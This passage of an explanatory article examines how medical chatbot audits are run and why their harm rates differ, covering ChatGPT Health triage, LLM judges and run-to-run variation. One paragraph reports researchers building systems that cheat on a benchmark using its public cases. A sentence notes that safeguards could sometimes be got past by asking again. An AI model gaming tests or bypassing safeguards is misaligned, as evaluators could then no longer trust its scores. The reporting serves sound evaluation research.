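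The overall differences are small, and the significance tests treated answers about the same patient as independent, so the exact order of the four formats may not be reliable. The differences on the emergency vignettes are much larger. In free text, the models reproduced the original headline figure almost exactly, but the underlying advice was different.

### Same-day advice counted as a miss

In every free-text "miss" on the emergency vignettes, the model recommended same-day medical care. For the DKA patient without blood results, the models typically wrote that this looked like DKA. They told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient could not check them. For the asthma patient without measurements, they recommended being seen within hours, at urgent care or an emergency department.

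Two LLM judges then converted each reply into a letter. They were told to score the main recommendation and ignore advice on what the patient should do if things turned out worse. The scale has nothing between "within 24–48 hours" and "now", so the judges marked "today" as C. When the models had to answer the same DKA message with a letter, they chose D in all 12 runs.

The scale therefore explains part of the low free-text score, though perhaps not all of it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that the models wrote a new answer in each format, so their advice may have changed along with the scoring. Someone with DKA is also safer going to hospital immediately than stopping to look for a ketone test. But the scoring treats "get seen today" and "see a doctor within 24–48 hours" as equal, although the first is clearly better advice.

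The judges were another source of uncertainty, disagreeing on 11.5% of answers. For the DKA patient without blood results, one judge counted 3 of 12 replies as sending the patient to the emergency department, and the other counted 6. When the models answered the original wording in free text, accuracy was 78.9% by one judge's grades and 82.2% by the other's. That gap is slightly larger than the 3.1-point drop the study found for free text. Ramaswamy's team avoided this problem by using letter answers, which nobody has to interpret.

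A physician on Fraile Navarro's team also checked a sample of the answers, chosen to include many difficult ones. The physician rated 20 of 23 as safe, including two of the same-day replies to the emergency vignettes. But for more than half of the 15 most contested answers, the physician chose a level of urgency outside the range the original panel had accepted. The physician also disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department.

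Medical Economics quotes Ramaswamy telling NBC News that "any doctor" would send one of the under-triaged patients to the emergency department. The physician's dissent makes that hard to maintain for the asthma case, but it does not overturn the judgement of a panel of three, particularly for the version with raised carbon dioxide. The panel members and the dissenting physician were all authors on the papers concerned, so it would help to have emergency physicians who worked on neither study grade the asthma case again.

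### Neither version tested ChatGPT Health

Both versions of the preprint tested general-purpose models, whereas ChatGPT Health combines a model with OpenAI's instructions and settings. In January, ChatGPT Health ran on GPT-5-mini, which the preprint does not name. Instructions alone can make a large difference. In a single-run side test, Fraile Navarro's team told models to reason like an experienced frontline clinician and choose one of four levels of care. GPT-5.3 Instant then got 90% right, compared with about 74% in plain free text.

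For the same reason, the 17% in the table does not refute the 52%. The replication used only the basic variant of each vignette, and on those variants ChatGPT Health missed one of four emergencies. The fair comparison is therefore between 17% and 25%, though the 25% comes from only four answers. Most of ChatGPT Health's errors were in variants that the replication left out. For the asthma patient with measurements, it chose D for the basic variant but C for 13 of the other 15. Ramaswamy's team ran each variant only once, so the cause could be the changed details or run-to-run variation.

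The closest comparison is a smaller test in the preprint, which used the original instructions and all 16 variants of the two emergency vignettes without measurements. For the asthma patient, GPT-5.2 chose D, the panel's answer, all 16 times, while ChatGPT Health had chosen it once. Both had to answer with one of the same letters, so that requirement cannot be the whole explanation. The model inside ChatGPT Health, or the way OpenAI had set it up, probably played a part.

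Claude Opus 4.6 chose D for the asthma patient in 7 of the 16 variants, so ChatGPT Health was not the only model to have trouble with this case. For the DKA patient, it chose D in all eight variants where no friend or relative offered reassurance, but in only one of the eight where someone did. Ramaswamy's team had found no such effect for ChatGPT Health in clear-cut cases. Evidently, one model's results don't reliably show how another will respond, even to identical messages.

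### What is known about the product

*Nature Medicine* does not appear to have published a formal reply to the paper. The main challenge to it is still a preprint, which its authors plan to extend for a journal.

ChatGPT Health had a real fault in January 2026. Under the test's instructions, it repeatedly told an asthma patient that a doctor's visit within 24–48 hours was soon enough, when three physicians wanted emergency care. It occasionally did the same for a patient with DKA, a case where the reference standard is much harder to dispute. These results are enough to warn people not to rely on ChatGPT Health when a condition is getting worse, but the test covered too few conditions to support a general claim that it missed half of emergencies. Also, no one outside OpenAI knows what it would have told these patients in an ordinary conversation.

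The product has also changed. In June, OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 Instant was better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reports the company's claim that every GPT-5.6 model beats GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional. Neither claim shows how the current product would handle the asthma patient, and nobody seems to have published results from rerunning the original messages on it.

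A simple rerun would still leave out the conversation between patient and model. Of the preprint's free-text answers to patients' messages, 60% made the advice depend on information the model did not have, such as a glucose reading, and 37% included at least one question for the patient. The study stopped before the patient could reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's replies in advance, so that every model gets the same answer to the same question.

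For ChatGPT Health, researchers would need to do this in the app, with many more than two emergencies. Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, says in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that the real test is how such tools perform in real-world triage, where he says human clinicians still do better.

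## Why do audits of similar chatbots report such different rates of harm?

Audits of medical chatbots other than ChatGPT Health also disagree widely, reporting failure rates from about 3% to 50%. Some of that range reflects real differences between systems, but much of it comes from which questions researchers chose and what they counted as a failure.

The highest figure comes from an audit in *BMJ Open*, which tested five chatbots in February 2025. Half of their answers were "problematic", according to BMJ Group's press release, *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, had tested four chatbots a few months earlier, and their physicians judged 5% to 13.5% of answers unsafe, depending on the chatbot. The latest version of *First,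 do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), the preprint that Klaus and MacCarthy cited, reports a potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The systems include four tools built for clinicians, which may be why the range starts well below the 8.9% that Klaus and MacCarthy gave for GPT-5.5.

| Audit | Questions | Systems | Graders | Definition of failure | Denominator | Result |
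|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BMJ Open* audit | 50 prompts on topics prone to misinformation, written to invite error | 5 chatbots | The researchers, using preset criteria | Could lead a lay user to ineffective treatment or harm | 250 answers | 50% |
| Draelos and colleagues | 222 common health searches | 4 chatbots | 15 physicians, one per question | Could harm a patient who acted on it | 222 answers per chatbot | 5–13.5% |
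| Wu and colleagues, latest version | 100 doctors' questions to specialists, plus 1,000 variants | 20 LLMs and 4 clinical tools | An LLM judge, using physicians' ratings | At least one potentially severe error, including omissions | Cases | 2.9–24.6% |

The teams in the first two rows both tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's chatbot, and the later audit found the higher rate, so progress in the models does not explain the gap. The definition of failure explains more. Draelos and colleagues also reported a "problematic" rate, which ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama, much closer to the *BMJ Open* figure. But the two teams defined "problematic" differently. Draelos and colleagues counted any answer worse than what a board-certified physician would write, so a safe but confusing answer could qualify.

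### One set of answers, three failure rates

Suppose a team collects 100 answers from one chatbot, and its three physicians find something wrong with 50. Thirty are merely poor. One of these recommends zinc lozenges for a cold without mentioning that the evidence for them is weak. Another 12 could hurt some of the people who follow them. One suggests potassium-rich foods for high blood pressure, but these foods can be dangerous for people with kidney disease. For the last eight, all three physicians agree that the harm could be severe. One tells the parents of a feverish six-week-old to wait until morning.

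The same chatbot has a failure rate of 50% if a failure is any answer worse than a physician's, 20% if it is an answer that could harm someone, and 8% if three physicians must agree that the harm could be severe. All three figures are correct, but someone who saw them in separate headlines would probably think they described different chatbots.

In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice questions about radiology. A radiologist had labelled each option "high-risk" if acting on it could plausibly cause meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement, and "unsafe" if it directly supported an unsafe diagnosis or recommendation. Without reference material, the models averaged 26.5% wrong answers, 12.0% high-risk answers and 1.8% unsafe ones. The highest of these rates is almost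 15 times the lowest, though all three describe the same set of answers.

The definition of harm can also change which system looks better. Letting the models use a multi-step search of a radiology website, instead of a single lookup, raised their accuracy from 76.0% to 78.1% but also raised the high-risk rate from 9.6% to 10.3%.

### Which questions the researchers ask

Draelos and colleagues used questions that search engines suggest to their users, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?" They kept only those asking for advice on diagnosis or treatment, because bad answers to these are the most likely to hurt someone. The *BMJ Open* researchers picked topics where misinformation is already common, such as stem cells and athletic performance, and worded their prompts to "strain" the chatbots towards bad advice. A question like "Which raw milk is best for building immunity?" could lead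 the chatbot to accept a false assumption, unlike the more neutral "Is raw milk safe to drink?"

Audits should include leading questions because real users ask them, and finding a rare fault with ordinary questions might take thousands of attempts. But the failure rate then depends on how strongly the questions steer the chatbot toward a problematic answer. According to BMJ Group, the *BMJ Open* team acknowledged that its approach may have overstated how common problematic answers are.

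The form of the question also mattered. Open-ended prompts, typically requests for a list, produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers, and closed prompts, often with one correct answer, produced the rest. This is probably because each item on a list is another chance to include something bad.

NOHARM's questions are difficult for a different reason. They came from primary care doctors at Stanford who were unsure enough to ask a specialist for help. Wu and colleagues describe the cases as generally low in urgency but perplexing, and warn that their findings may not apply to straightforward visits.

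A few hard questions can have a large effect on the overall rate. In the radiology test, 15 of the 200 questions accounted for at least a third of all high-risk errors when the models had no reference material. Without those 15, the high-risk rate would have been below 9% instead of 12%.

None of these question sets is a representative sample of what people ask chatbots, because the companies have not released one, so it is risky to apply an audit's rate to the whole population. Draelos and colleagues estimate over 2 million unsafe answers a month by multiplying their lowest unsafe rate, 5%, by 43 million questions. But 43 million is their count of Americans who ask at least one medical question a month, not the number of questions, and the 5% comes from questions chosen for their potential to cause harm, so the true number could be much higher or lower.

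### Whether silence counts as harm

An early test of ChatGPT, *A vignette-based evaluation of ChatGPT's ability*, rated 93 of 96 answers appropriate because they did not explicitly violate medical guidelines. But 34 of the 96 contained no recommendation, so at least 31 answers were rated appropriate without advising the patient to do anything.

NOHARM penalises that kind of answer heavily. For each case, physicians have rated a list of possible actions, about 42 on average. A system makes an error if it recommends a harmful action or leaves out a necessary one. In the first version, omissions accounted for 76.6% of severe errors, so an audit that looked only for bad advice would have missed about three-quarters of them.

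The list itself accounts for part of that result. Omissions would make up 63.9% of severe errors even if a system chose actions at random. Wu and colleagues also say that their LLM judge is very strict and often marks an action as missing when the answer implies it but doesn't state it. Many omissions concern counselling and follow-up, which a model might not treat as part of the question. General-purpose models did best when they were instructed to give a complete plan.

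*IatroBench* (2026), a test of six models, scores harmful advice and harmful omissions separately, with higher scores meaning more harm. GPT-5.2 scored lower than Claude Opus on harmful advice (0.09 against 0.16) but higher on harmful omissions (1.13 against 0.79). Which model is safer depends on how much weight a reader gives to each kind of harm.

### What goes in the denominator

The four chatbots that Draelos and colleagues tested gave problematic answers 31% of the time. At least one of the four gave a problematic answer to 142 of the 222 questions (64%), and all four did so for nine (4%). A report could use any of these figures, depending on whether it measures the average across chatbots, the worst answer to each question or the failures that all the chatbots share.

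Counting errors instead of cases makes a similar difference. In NOHARM's first version, the worst systems made about 40 severe errors over the 100 cases. Some cases contained several severe errors, so the highest share of cases with at least one was 22.2%. The preprint's abstract gave this rate as "up to 22.2%". PPC Land left out "up to" and wrote in its headline that AI medical models make severe errors in 22% of cases, although the best system's rate was about 9%.

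Some audits count chatbots rather than answers. Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026), in *Do No Harm?*, tested 1,500 custom medical chatbots from OpenAI's online store and reported the share that fell below various cut-offs. An LLM judge put 25–30% below the cut-off for factual accuracy, while 59% and 63% fell below the cut-offs on two automatic measures of how well the text matched a reference. These figures do not show how often a user would get a bad answer, because a few chatbots in the store have hundreds of thousands of conversations while most have fewer than 100.

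Even a publisher's summary can leave the count unclear. BMJ Group writes that xAI's Grok gave more highly problematic answers than expected (29 out of 50). That would leave only about 21 highly problematic answers for the other four chatbots combined, which is hard to reconcile with the statement in the same sentence that the chatbots did not differ significantly in quality. The 29 probably includes answers that were only "somewhat" problematic.

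### Where physicians draw the line

Three physicians rated each action in NOHARM from 1 to 9. A 9 means that leaving the action out could cause severe harm, an 8 moderate harm and a 7 mild harm. The low end of the scale works the same way for actions that a system should not recommend. Wu and colleagues count ratings as agreeing if they fall within three neighbouring points, and by that rule the physicians agreed on 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 therefore count as agreement, even though one physician expects mild harm and another severe harm.

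For the harm rates, Wu and colleagues used a much stricter rule. They counted an error as severe only if all three physicians called it severe, and otherwise assigned it a lower level. Requiring only two of the three could have raised the severe-harm rates but not lowered them. In the first version, every system also made at least 57 moderate and 104 mild errors over the 100 cases.

Physicians often disagree about how safe a response is. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a study in Nigeria, clinicians agreed less about safety than about the other qualities they rated, with a kappa of 0.44 to 0.50. The paper suggests that some clinicians may tolerate more risk than others, or expect more cautious wording.

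This matters for Draelos and colleagues' rates because only one physician graded the answers to each question, so a strict grader could have raised the rate for a whole group of questions. Their comparison of the four chatbots is more reliable because the same physician graded all four answers to a question without knowing which chatbot wrote which.

The harm rate also depends on which physicians do the rating. Of the 29 who rated NOHARM's actions, 23 were specialists or subspecialists, and the ratings mainly reflect practice in academic medical centres. A family doctor might regard some of the tests on their list as optional. If so, leaving them out would not count as an error, and the harm rates would fall.

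### What an LLM judge can and cannot grade

LLM judges are popular because physicians' time is expensive. NOHARM's latest version uses Google's Gemini models to find each action in an answer and match it to the list. Wu and colleagues compared the results with three physicians' labels for 1,410 actions. The judge agreed with the physicians (kappa 0.80) about as well as they agreed with one another (kappa 0.78).

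That is good evidence, but the judge's task was fairly simple. Physicians had already decided how harmful each action was, so the judge only had to identify whether the action was present. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, Doshi (2026) had three LLM judges rate the risk themselves and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Alpha was 0.53 to 0.71 for features with explicit wording, such as doses and advice on urgency. It was no higher than 0.31 for overconfident claims and mentions of high-risk drugs, which take clinical judgement to assess.

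*IatroBench* used an Opus model to produce its main scores, and Opus had the lowest omission score of the six models. Opus may have deserved that score, but judges are biased towards their own model family, so a judge from another company would make the result more convincing. Wu and colleagues checked for this bias by using several judges, and found that Claude and Gemini also ranked OpenAI's models highest.

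A grader working from a fixed list, whether human or LLM, can miss a danger that isn't on the list. Draelos and colleagues make this criticism of OpenAI's HealthBench. The physicians in their own study could object to anything, and they noticed that several chatbots recommended water for infants, which can be fatal. But without a fixed list, another physician might object to different things.

### How NOHARM's figures moved

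A preprint's figures can change even when its cases stay the same. Both versions of NOHARM in the table use 100 cases and the same number of possible actions.

| | First version, December 2025 | Latest version, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems tested | 31 | 24 |
| Material | 100 cases | 100 cases and 1,000 variants |
| Cases with potential for severe harm | 8.7–22.2% | 2.9–24.6% |
| Same measure for doing nothing | About 29% | 37% |
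| Physicians tested | 10, without AI | 101, with and without AI |

The most revealing row is for an imaginary system that never recommends any treatment or test. Wu and colleagues included it to show how much harm inaction could cause. Its rate rose from 29% to 37% between the two versions. Because such a system cannot get better or worse, the rise must come from the benchmark, either from its scoring or from a change in what "doing nothing" means (the first version's imaginary system offered reassurance). The same changes may have moved the rates of the real systems, so the difference between the two versions does not measure progress.

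The main score changed as well. The first version reported separate scores for safety, completeness and restraint, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best safety score. The latest version combines good and bad recommendations into one score, in which a severe harm weighs 24 times as much as a mild one. This version uses a Gemini 2.5 Pro answer as its example of a weaker response.

When tools are compared on several scores, more than one can also claim to rank first. On 15 July, *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study* (Mullie, 2026) claimed first place for Doximity's clinical tool. Two weeks later, AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) claimed first place for AMBOSS's tool and listed Doximity among those it had beaten. Each claim may be accurate for some score, but the clinical tools did not differ significantly in their rate of potential severe harm.

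### Why an average of audits can mislead

A meta-analysis is best at settling such disagreements when the studies measure the same thing. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) pooled four studies of how empathetic people found replies from LLMs and physicians. On average, the LLMs scored about one standard deviation higher (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.60; I² = 73%).

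I² estimates how much of the variation between studies' results goes beyond what chance would produce. Its calculation starts with a quantity called Q, which adds up the squared distances between each study's result and the pooled average, giving more weight to more precise studies. If the studies differed only by chance, Q would be about *k* − 1, where *k* is the number of studies. I² is the excess as a share of Q:

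I² = (Q − (*k* − 1)) / Q

With four studies, chance alone would give a Q of about 3. An I² of 73% means that Q was about 11, since (11 − 3)/11 is roughly 0.73. So about three-quarters of the variation probably reflects real differences between the studies, such as their questions, raters or models, but I² cannot show which. I² is also imprecise with only four studies. A high value does not necessarily mean that the results are far apart, because small differences between large studies can produce a high I².

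The confidence interval describes the average effect, so a new study's result could easily fall outside it. Richter and colleagues did not formally rate the certainty of the evidence or use a standard tool to assess bias, and some of the studies did not fully report which model they had tested. The result also concerns empathy, which does not indicate safety, since a warm reply can still advise someone with a heart attack to rest.

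Harm audits are even harder to pool. Combining the "problematic" answers from the *BMJ Open* audit and from Draelos and colleagues would give a rate of 35%, with an I² of about 97% if every answer is treated as independent. That rate would not describe any one chatbot, type of question or definition of "problematic". It would also have been higher if Draelos and colleagues had asked fewer questions, because their audit would then have had less weight. For audits as different as these, a table of separate results is more informative than an average.

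### Should audits share a common core?

One argument for varied methods is that different tests find different faults. Doshi found almost no correlation (−0.065) between factual errors and risky language in 300 answers from six small models. An audit that checked only facts would therefore miss many risky instructions. The doctors' questions in NOHARM would also have missed a fault, since they could not show whether a chatbot goes along with a patient's false belief about stem cells.

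A single standard test would also give companies a target to train for. To show this risk, Wu and colleagues used the 30% of NOHARM cases they had made public to build two systems designed to cheat on the test. Both did almost perfectly on those cases and clearly worse on the hidden ones. None of the real systems showed this pattern.

This variety makes the audits' results impossible to compare. In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, Feier, Kocaman and colleagues call this kind of testing "fragmented" and propose a unified framework. They work for a health AI company, John Snow Labs, and might benefit if others adopted it, but the problem they describe is real. If one audit finds a harm rate of 8% and the next finds 20%, readers cannot tell whether chatbots have become more dangerous or the researchers used stricter criteria.

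If each team added a small set of shared questions to its own tests, that would probably solve most of this problem without losing the variety. Teams could also publish every answer with its grades, as Draelos and colleagues have promised to do. Others could then recount the answers under their own definitions of harm, so researchers would not need to agree on one. But teams would have to keep some of the shared questions private to limit contamination.

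## Can an audit be repeated when the answers change from run to run?

Shared questions would make audits comparable only if repeating an audit gave roughly the same result. "Repeating an audit" can mean three things: recalculating the figures from the original team's saved answers, putting the same questions to the same system again, or checking whether the conclusion holds for a different system, such as the next model. A finding can pass one of these checks and fail another, so "it didn't replicate" means little unless the reader knows which check failed.

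Recalculating a paper's figures doesn't require a chatbot, and it can still overturn a result. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Cross-Platform Evaluation of Large Language Model Safety in Pediatric Consultations*, tested three open-weight models on 300 questions of the kind anxious parents ask, and published the code, settings and answers. The larger of two Llama models scored 9.70 out of 15 for safety and the smaller one 10.36, which Zolfaghari presents as evidence that bigger models are not necessarily safer. But 24 requests to the larger model failed because the server was limiting traffic, and Zolfaghari scored each failure as zero. Over the 276 answers the model gave, its average is about 10.5, slightly above both smaller models. Zolfaghari writes that excluding the failures left the results "qualitatively unchanged", which is hard to reconcile with the paper's own averages.

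Zolfaghari asked each question only once, so the saved answers cannot show how much a second run would differ. Pressure from a parent made answers less safe in an earlier round with the same questions and older models, but it made all three models' answers safer in the new round. That may be progress, as Zolfaghari believes, but only 30 questions in the new comparison included pressure.

### Why the same question gets different answers

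Run-to-run variation begins with the random choice of words, and a setting called temperature controls how often the model picks less likely ones. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, measured the effect on triage by giving 45 vignettes to 22 OpenAI models ten times each. The model o4-mini-high gave both right and wrong answers on 20 of the 45 cases, while GPT-4.5 did so on none. A model can also be consistently wrong, as GPT-3.5 Turbo varied on only five cases but got 22 wrong every time.

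Kopka and colleagues also tried using the variation to improve accuracy. Taking the least urgent of the ten answers raised it by an average of four percentage points, because most of the models' errors were overly cautious. But the set contained only two emergencies, too few to show much of the danger in always picking the least urgent advice.

Averaging cancels out some of the variation between single answers, but a noticeable amount can remain. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tests how well models support clinical claims with quotations, reports three identical rounds. On one measure, GPT-5.4 mini scored 60.3%, 68.8% and 66.7%. Someone who saw only the first two scores might conclude that OpenAI had improved the model.

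A model's answers still vary when the temperature is set to zero, even though it then always picks the most likely option. This happens because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010.

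A company's server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. Other people's requests can therefore change the last digits of a calculation. When two words are almost equally likely, that change can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer follows from that word. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that an open-weight model gave 80 different answers when asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses were identical up to his birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

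After the researchers made the order of additions independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. This change slows the model by about 34% on average, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Researchers who run an open-weight model themselves can accept the slowdown, but those who test ChatGPT depend on OpenAI's servers and cannot make the change themselves. Fixing the seed, the number that makes random picks repeatable, is not enough. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a seed controls the picking of words but not the arithmetic behind it.

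Temperature zero can also hide failures. Suppose a chatbot choosing between "wait" and "go now" wrongly chooses "wait" 40% of the time. At temperature zero it would always choose "go now", and the audit would record no failures. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce variation. An audit meant to describe a consumer product should use the product's normal settings and measure the variation.

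Web search can also make answers vary, since the web changes and the model may open different pages each time. In *ALLMTS* (2026), a triage study with ten runs per case, the version with web search was the least consistent of four, changing its advice for 13 of 50 cases. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.3 three times on each of 401 questions from two general tests of bias and safety. In the ChatGPT app, turning on search raised the share of questions with inconsistent answers from 14.7% to 21.2% on one test but lowered it from 12.3% to 8.4% on the other.

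Consumer apps also add hidden instructions to the user's message, and they may add details remembered from earlier conversations. Researchers usually switch memory off so that one question cannot affect the next, but this removes a feature that real users have. One lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT tailored its health advice to a user's religion and failed to recommend immediate care for a blood clot in his lungs. An audit that starts every question in an empty conversation could not find a fault like that.

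Even the grading can vary from run to run. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), an LLM judge graded 82 items twice and gave the same verdict on 71. Recalculating an audit's failure rate therefore requires the original grades as well as the answers.

### The same questions through the app and the API

In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) at Duke University tested how much the access mode matters. They took 50 questions that patients had posted on a medical consultation website and put each one to both GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, three times through the ChatGPT app and three times through the API. This gave 600 answers, all from April 2026. Only GPT-5.4 could search the web.

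In August the team added ChatGPT Health, running on GPT-5.3. The team selected Health for all 50 questions, but the feature activated for only 42. The other eight were about someone else's health, so a parent asking about a sick child might not have got the Health version.

| | GPT-5.3, API | GPT-5.3, ChatGPT | GPT-5.3, ChatGPT Health | GPT-5.4, API | GPT-5.4, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 50 | 50 | 42 | 50 | 50 |
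| Words per answer | 268 | 377 | 373 | 425 | 451 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7.4 | 10.9 | 11.8 |
| Answers with emoji | 0.7% | 36.7% | 28.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Answers asking for more information | 54.0% | 76.0% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 52.0% |
| Answers stating a limit ("I can't") | 10.0% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 42.0% | 24.7% |
| Clinical concepts added per answer | 5.9 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 7.4 | 6.7 |

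The app's and the API's answers differed greatly in form, and several of these differences reversed between versions. With GPT-5.3, the app's answers were easier to read than the API's and more often included requests for more information. With GPT-5.4, they were harder to read and included such requests less often. Researchers therefore cannot correct an API result with a fixed adjustment for the app. The difference in requests also matters for safety, because a question about chest pain can reveal an emergency that the user did not mention.

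Pu and colleagues compared content by measuring overlap, the number of items two answers share divided by the number of distinct items across the two. If two answers each cite six webpages and have one in common, the overlap is 1 in 11, or 9%. Two GPT-5.4 answers to the same question through the same access mode each cited four or five webpages, and their overlap was only about 17–18%. Between the app and the API, it fell to 10.9%. Overlap was higher for whole websites, at 39% within a mode and 30% between modes. An audit of ChatGPT's sources based on one run would therefore describe a list that mostly changes on the next run.

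The clinical content was more stable. The team counted the diagnoses, tests, treatments and referrals that an answer added to what the patient had written. With GPT-5.3, two answers from the same mode shared 65.3% of these additions, and an app answer and an API answer shared 61.5%. Most of the difference between app and API answers was therefore run-to-run variation. ChatGPT Health was almost indistinguishable from standard ChatGPT on this measure.

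The levels of care that answers named, from self-care to calling 911, did not differ significantly between access modes beyond run-to-run variation. This is mildly reassuring for triage audits that use the API, but the measure is weak for that purpose. It includes every level an answer mentions, and the average GPT-5.3 answer mentions about three of the five. An answer that recommends a routine appointment, with the emergency department as a fallback, can therefore produce the same list as one that recommends going to the emergency department now and seeing a family doctor afterwards. Nobody graded whether the advice was correct, so the study cannot show which access mode is safer.

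The team collected the ChatGPT Health results over three months after the rest, which is another weakness. OpenAI's release notes list no update to GPT-5.3 in between, but the team could not check this independently. The team also made many comparisons without adjusting for their number, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The differences in length, reading level and requests for information are too large to be due to chance.

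Encarnación and colleagues found that only about 4% of the webpages cited for a question appeared in both app and API answers, even after pooling three runs of each. Refusals were rare, and none of the four questions that triggered one did so on every try, so a user could sometimes get past a safeguard by asking again. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. GPT-4o behaved worse through the API than in the app, but GPT-5 behaved worse in the app.

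### When the system changes but its name does not

A team that wants to rerun an audit may be unable to reach the same system. An API model's name can be an alias, such as "gpt-5.3-chat-latest", which leads to whichever version the company currently serves, or a dated snapshot, such as "gpt-5.4-2026-03-05", which is meant to stay fixed. OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 on 16 March 2026 without changing its name, so two papers that both name this model may have tested different versions.

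Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API model name two months apart and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. They used only 14 conversations for each combination of model and access mode, so chance may have contributed. An unannounced update is also a plausible cause. Companies can also change a model's hidden instructions without changing the model itself.

Companies can withdraw models quickly. By August, about four months after the Duke team collected its first answers, GPT-5.4 was no longer available in ChatGPT, so the team could not test ChatGPT Health with it. Some companies redirect requests for an old model to its replacement. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.5 Flash to develop its questions, but by the main test, Google was sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.6 Flash. The researchers noticed and left the older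 model out; otherwise, they would have published the new model's results under the old model's name.

Recording the model version that the server returns with each answer is an easy precaution. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* requested one judge by an alias in its main runs and did not log the version. It did log the version in a separate stability test on the same day, and the server returned the same one for all 2,250 requests, so the main runs probably used that version too.

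Researchers can record much less when they test the app. For the ChatGPT Health triage test, Ramaswamy and colleagues list in their supplement the model as displayed on screen, the region and the dates, and report that five team members used different computers and browsers. They give no version for the hidden instructions, which OpenAI does not show to users. Anyone who repeated the procedure exactly would now be testing a later version of the product. If the result differed, the cause could be an update, chance or both.

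### Why more runs cannot replace more questions

Repeated runs reveal how much chance affects an audit, but they are a poor substitute for new questions. Suppose researchers put *n* questions to a chatbot *m* times each, and question *i* has a probability *p*ᵢ of getting a failed answer. If they drew the questions at random from all those they care about, the variance of the audit's failure rate is:

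Var(*p*ᵢ)/*n* + E[*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)]/(*nm*)

Var(*p*ᵢ) measures how much the questions differ in their chance of failure, and E[*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)] is the average run-to-run variation on a single question. More runs increase *m*, which shrinks only the run-to-run part. The uncertainty from the choice of questions stays the same unless researchers add questions.

Miller illustrates an equivalent formula with questions spread evenly from ones the model always gets wrong to ones it always gets right. Var(*p*ᵢ) is then 1/12, and the average run-to-run variance is 1/6. With 50 questions asked once each, the standard error (the typical distance between the audit's rate and the true one) is 7.1 percentage points. Asking each question three times reduces it to 5.3 points, and even a million runs would only reduce it to 4.1. Asking 150 different questions once each also gives 4.1 points and requires no more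 answers than asking 50 questions three times.

How much a second run adds to an audit depends on how the failures are spread across the questions. If a chatbot always fails on one question in ten and never on the others, a second run adds nothing. If another chatbot fails on every question one time in ten, a second run is as informative as a new set of questions. Both have a failure rate of 10%, and an auditor can't tell them apart from a single run. But a company could look for a specific gap in the first chatbot's knowledge, whereas the second could give anyone dangerous advice on any question.

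Kelly and colleagues tested recent models on 544 prompts that are easy for people and need no medical knowledge. One asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in groups of four similar tasks, and the researchers ran each prompt six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. The researchers estimated that if these models tried each prompt in a group four times, they would get all 16 answers right 85.8% of the time on average.

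The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the stricter measure. If its failures had been scattered at random, the stricter score would have been only about 70% (0.978 to the 16th power), so its failures were concentrated on certain prompts. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the stricter measure came from prompts that a model failed every time, and the rest came from prompts that it failed only sometimes.

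The single-try score matters to someone who asks a chatbot one question, but a clinic that relies on a tool for similar patients every day needs the stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure, so tools with similar single-try scores can differ a lot in reliability.

For a medical audit with a limited budget, it makes sense to use most of the budget for new questions and run each one about three times. The team could then run a small random subset ten or more times to better estimate how much the answers vary between runs.

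### What 33 failures in 64 answers can show

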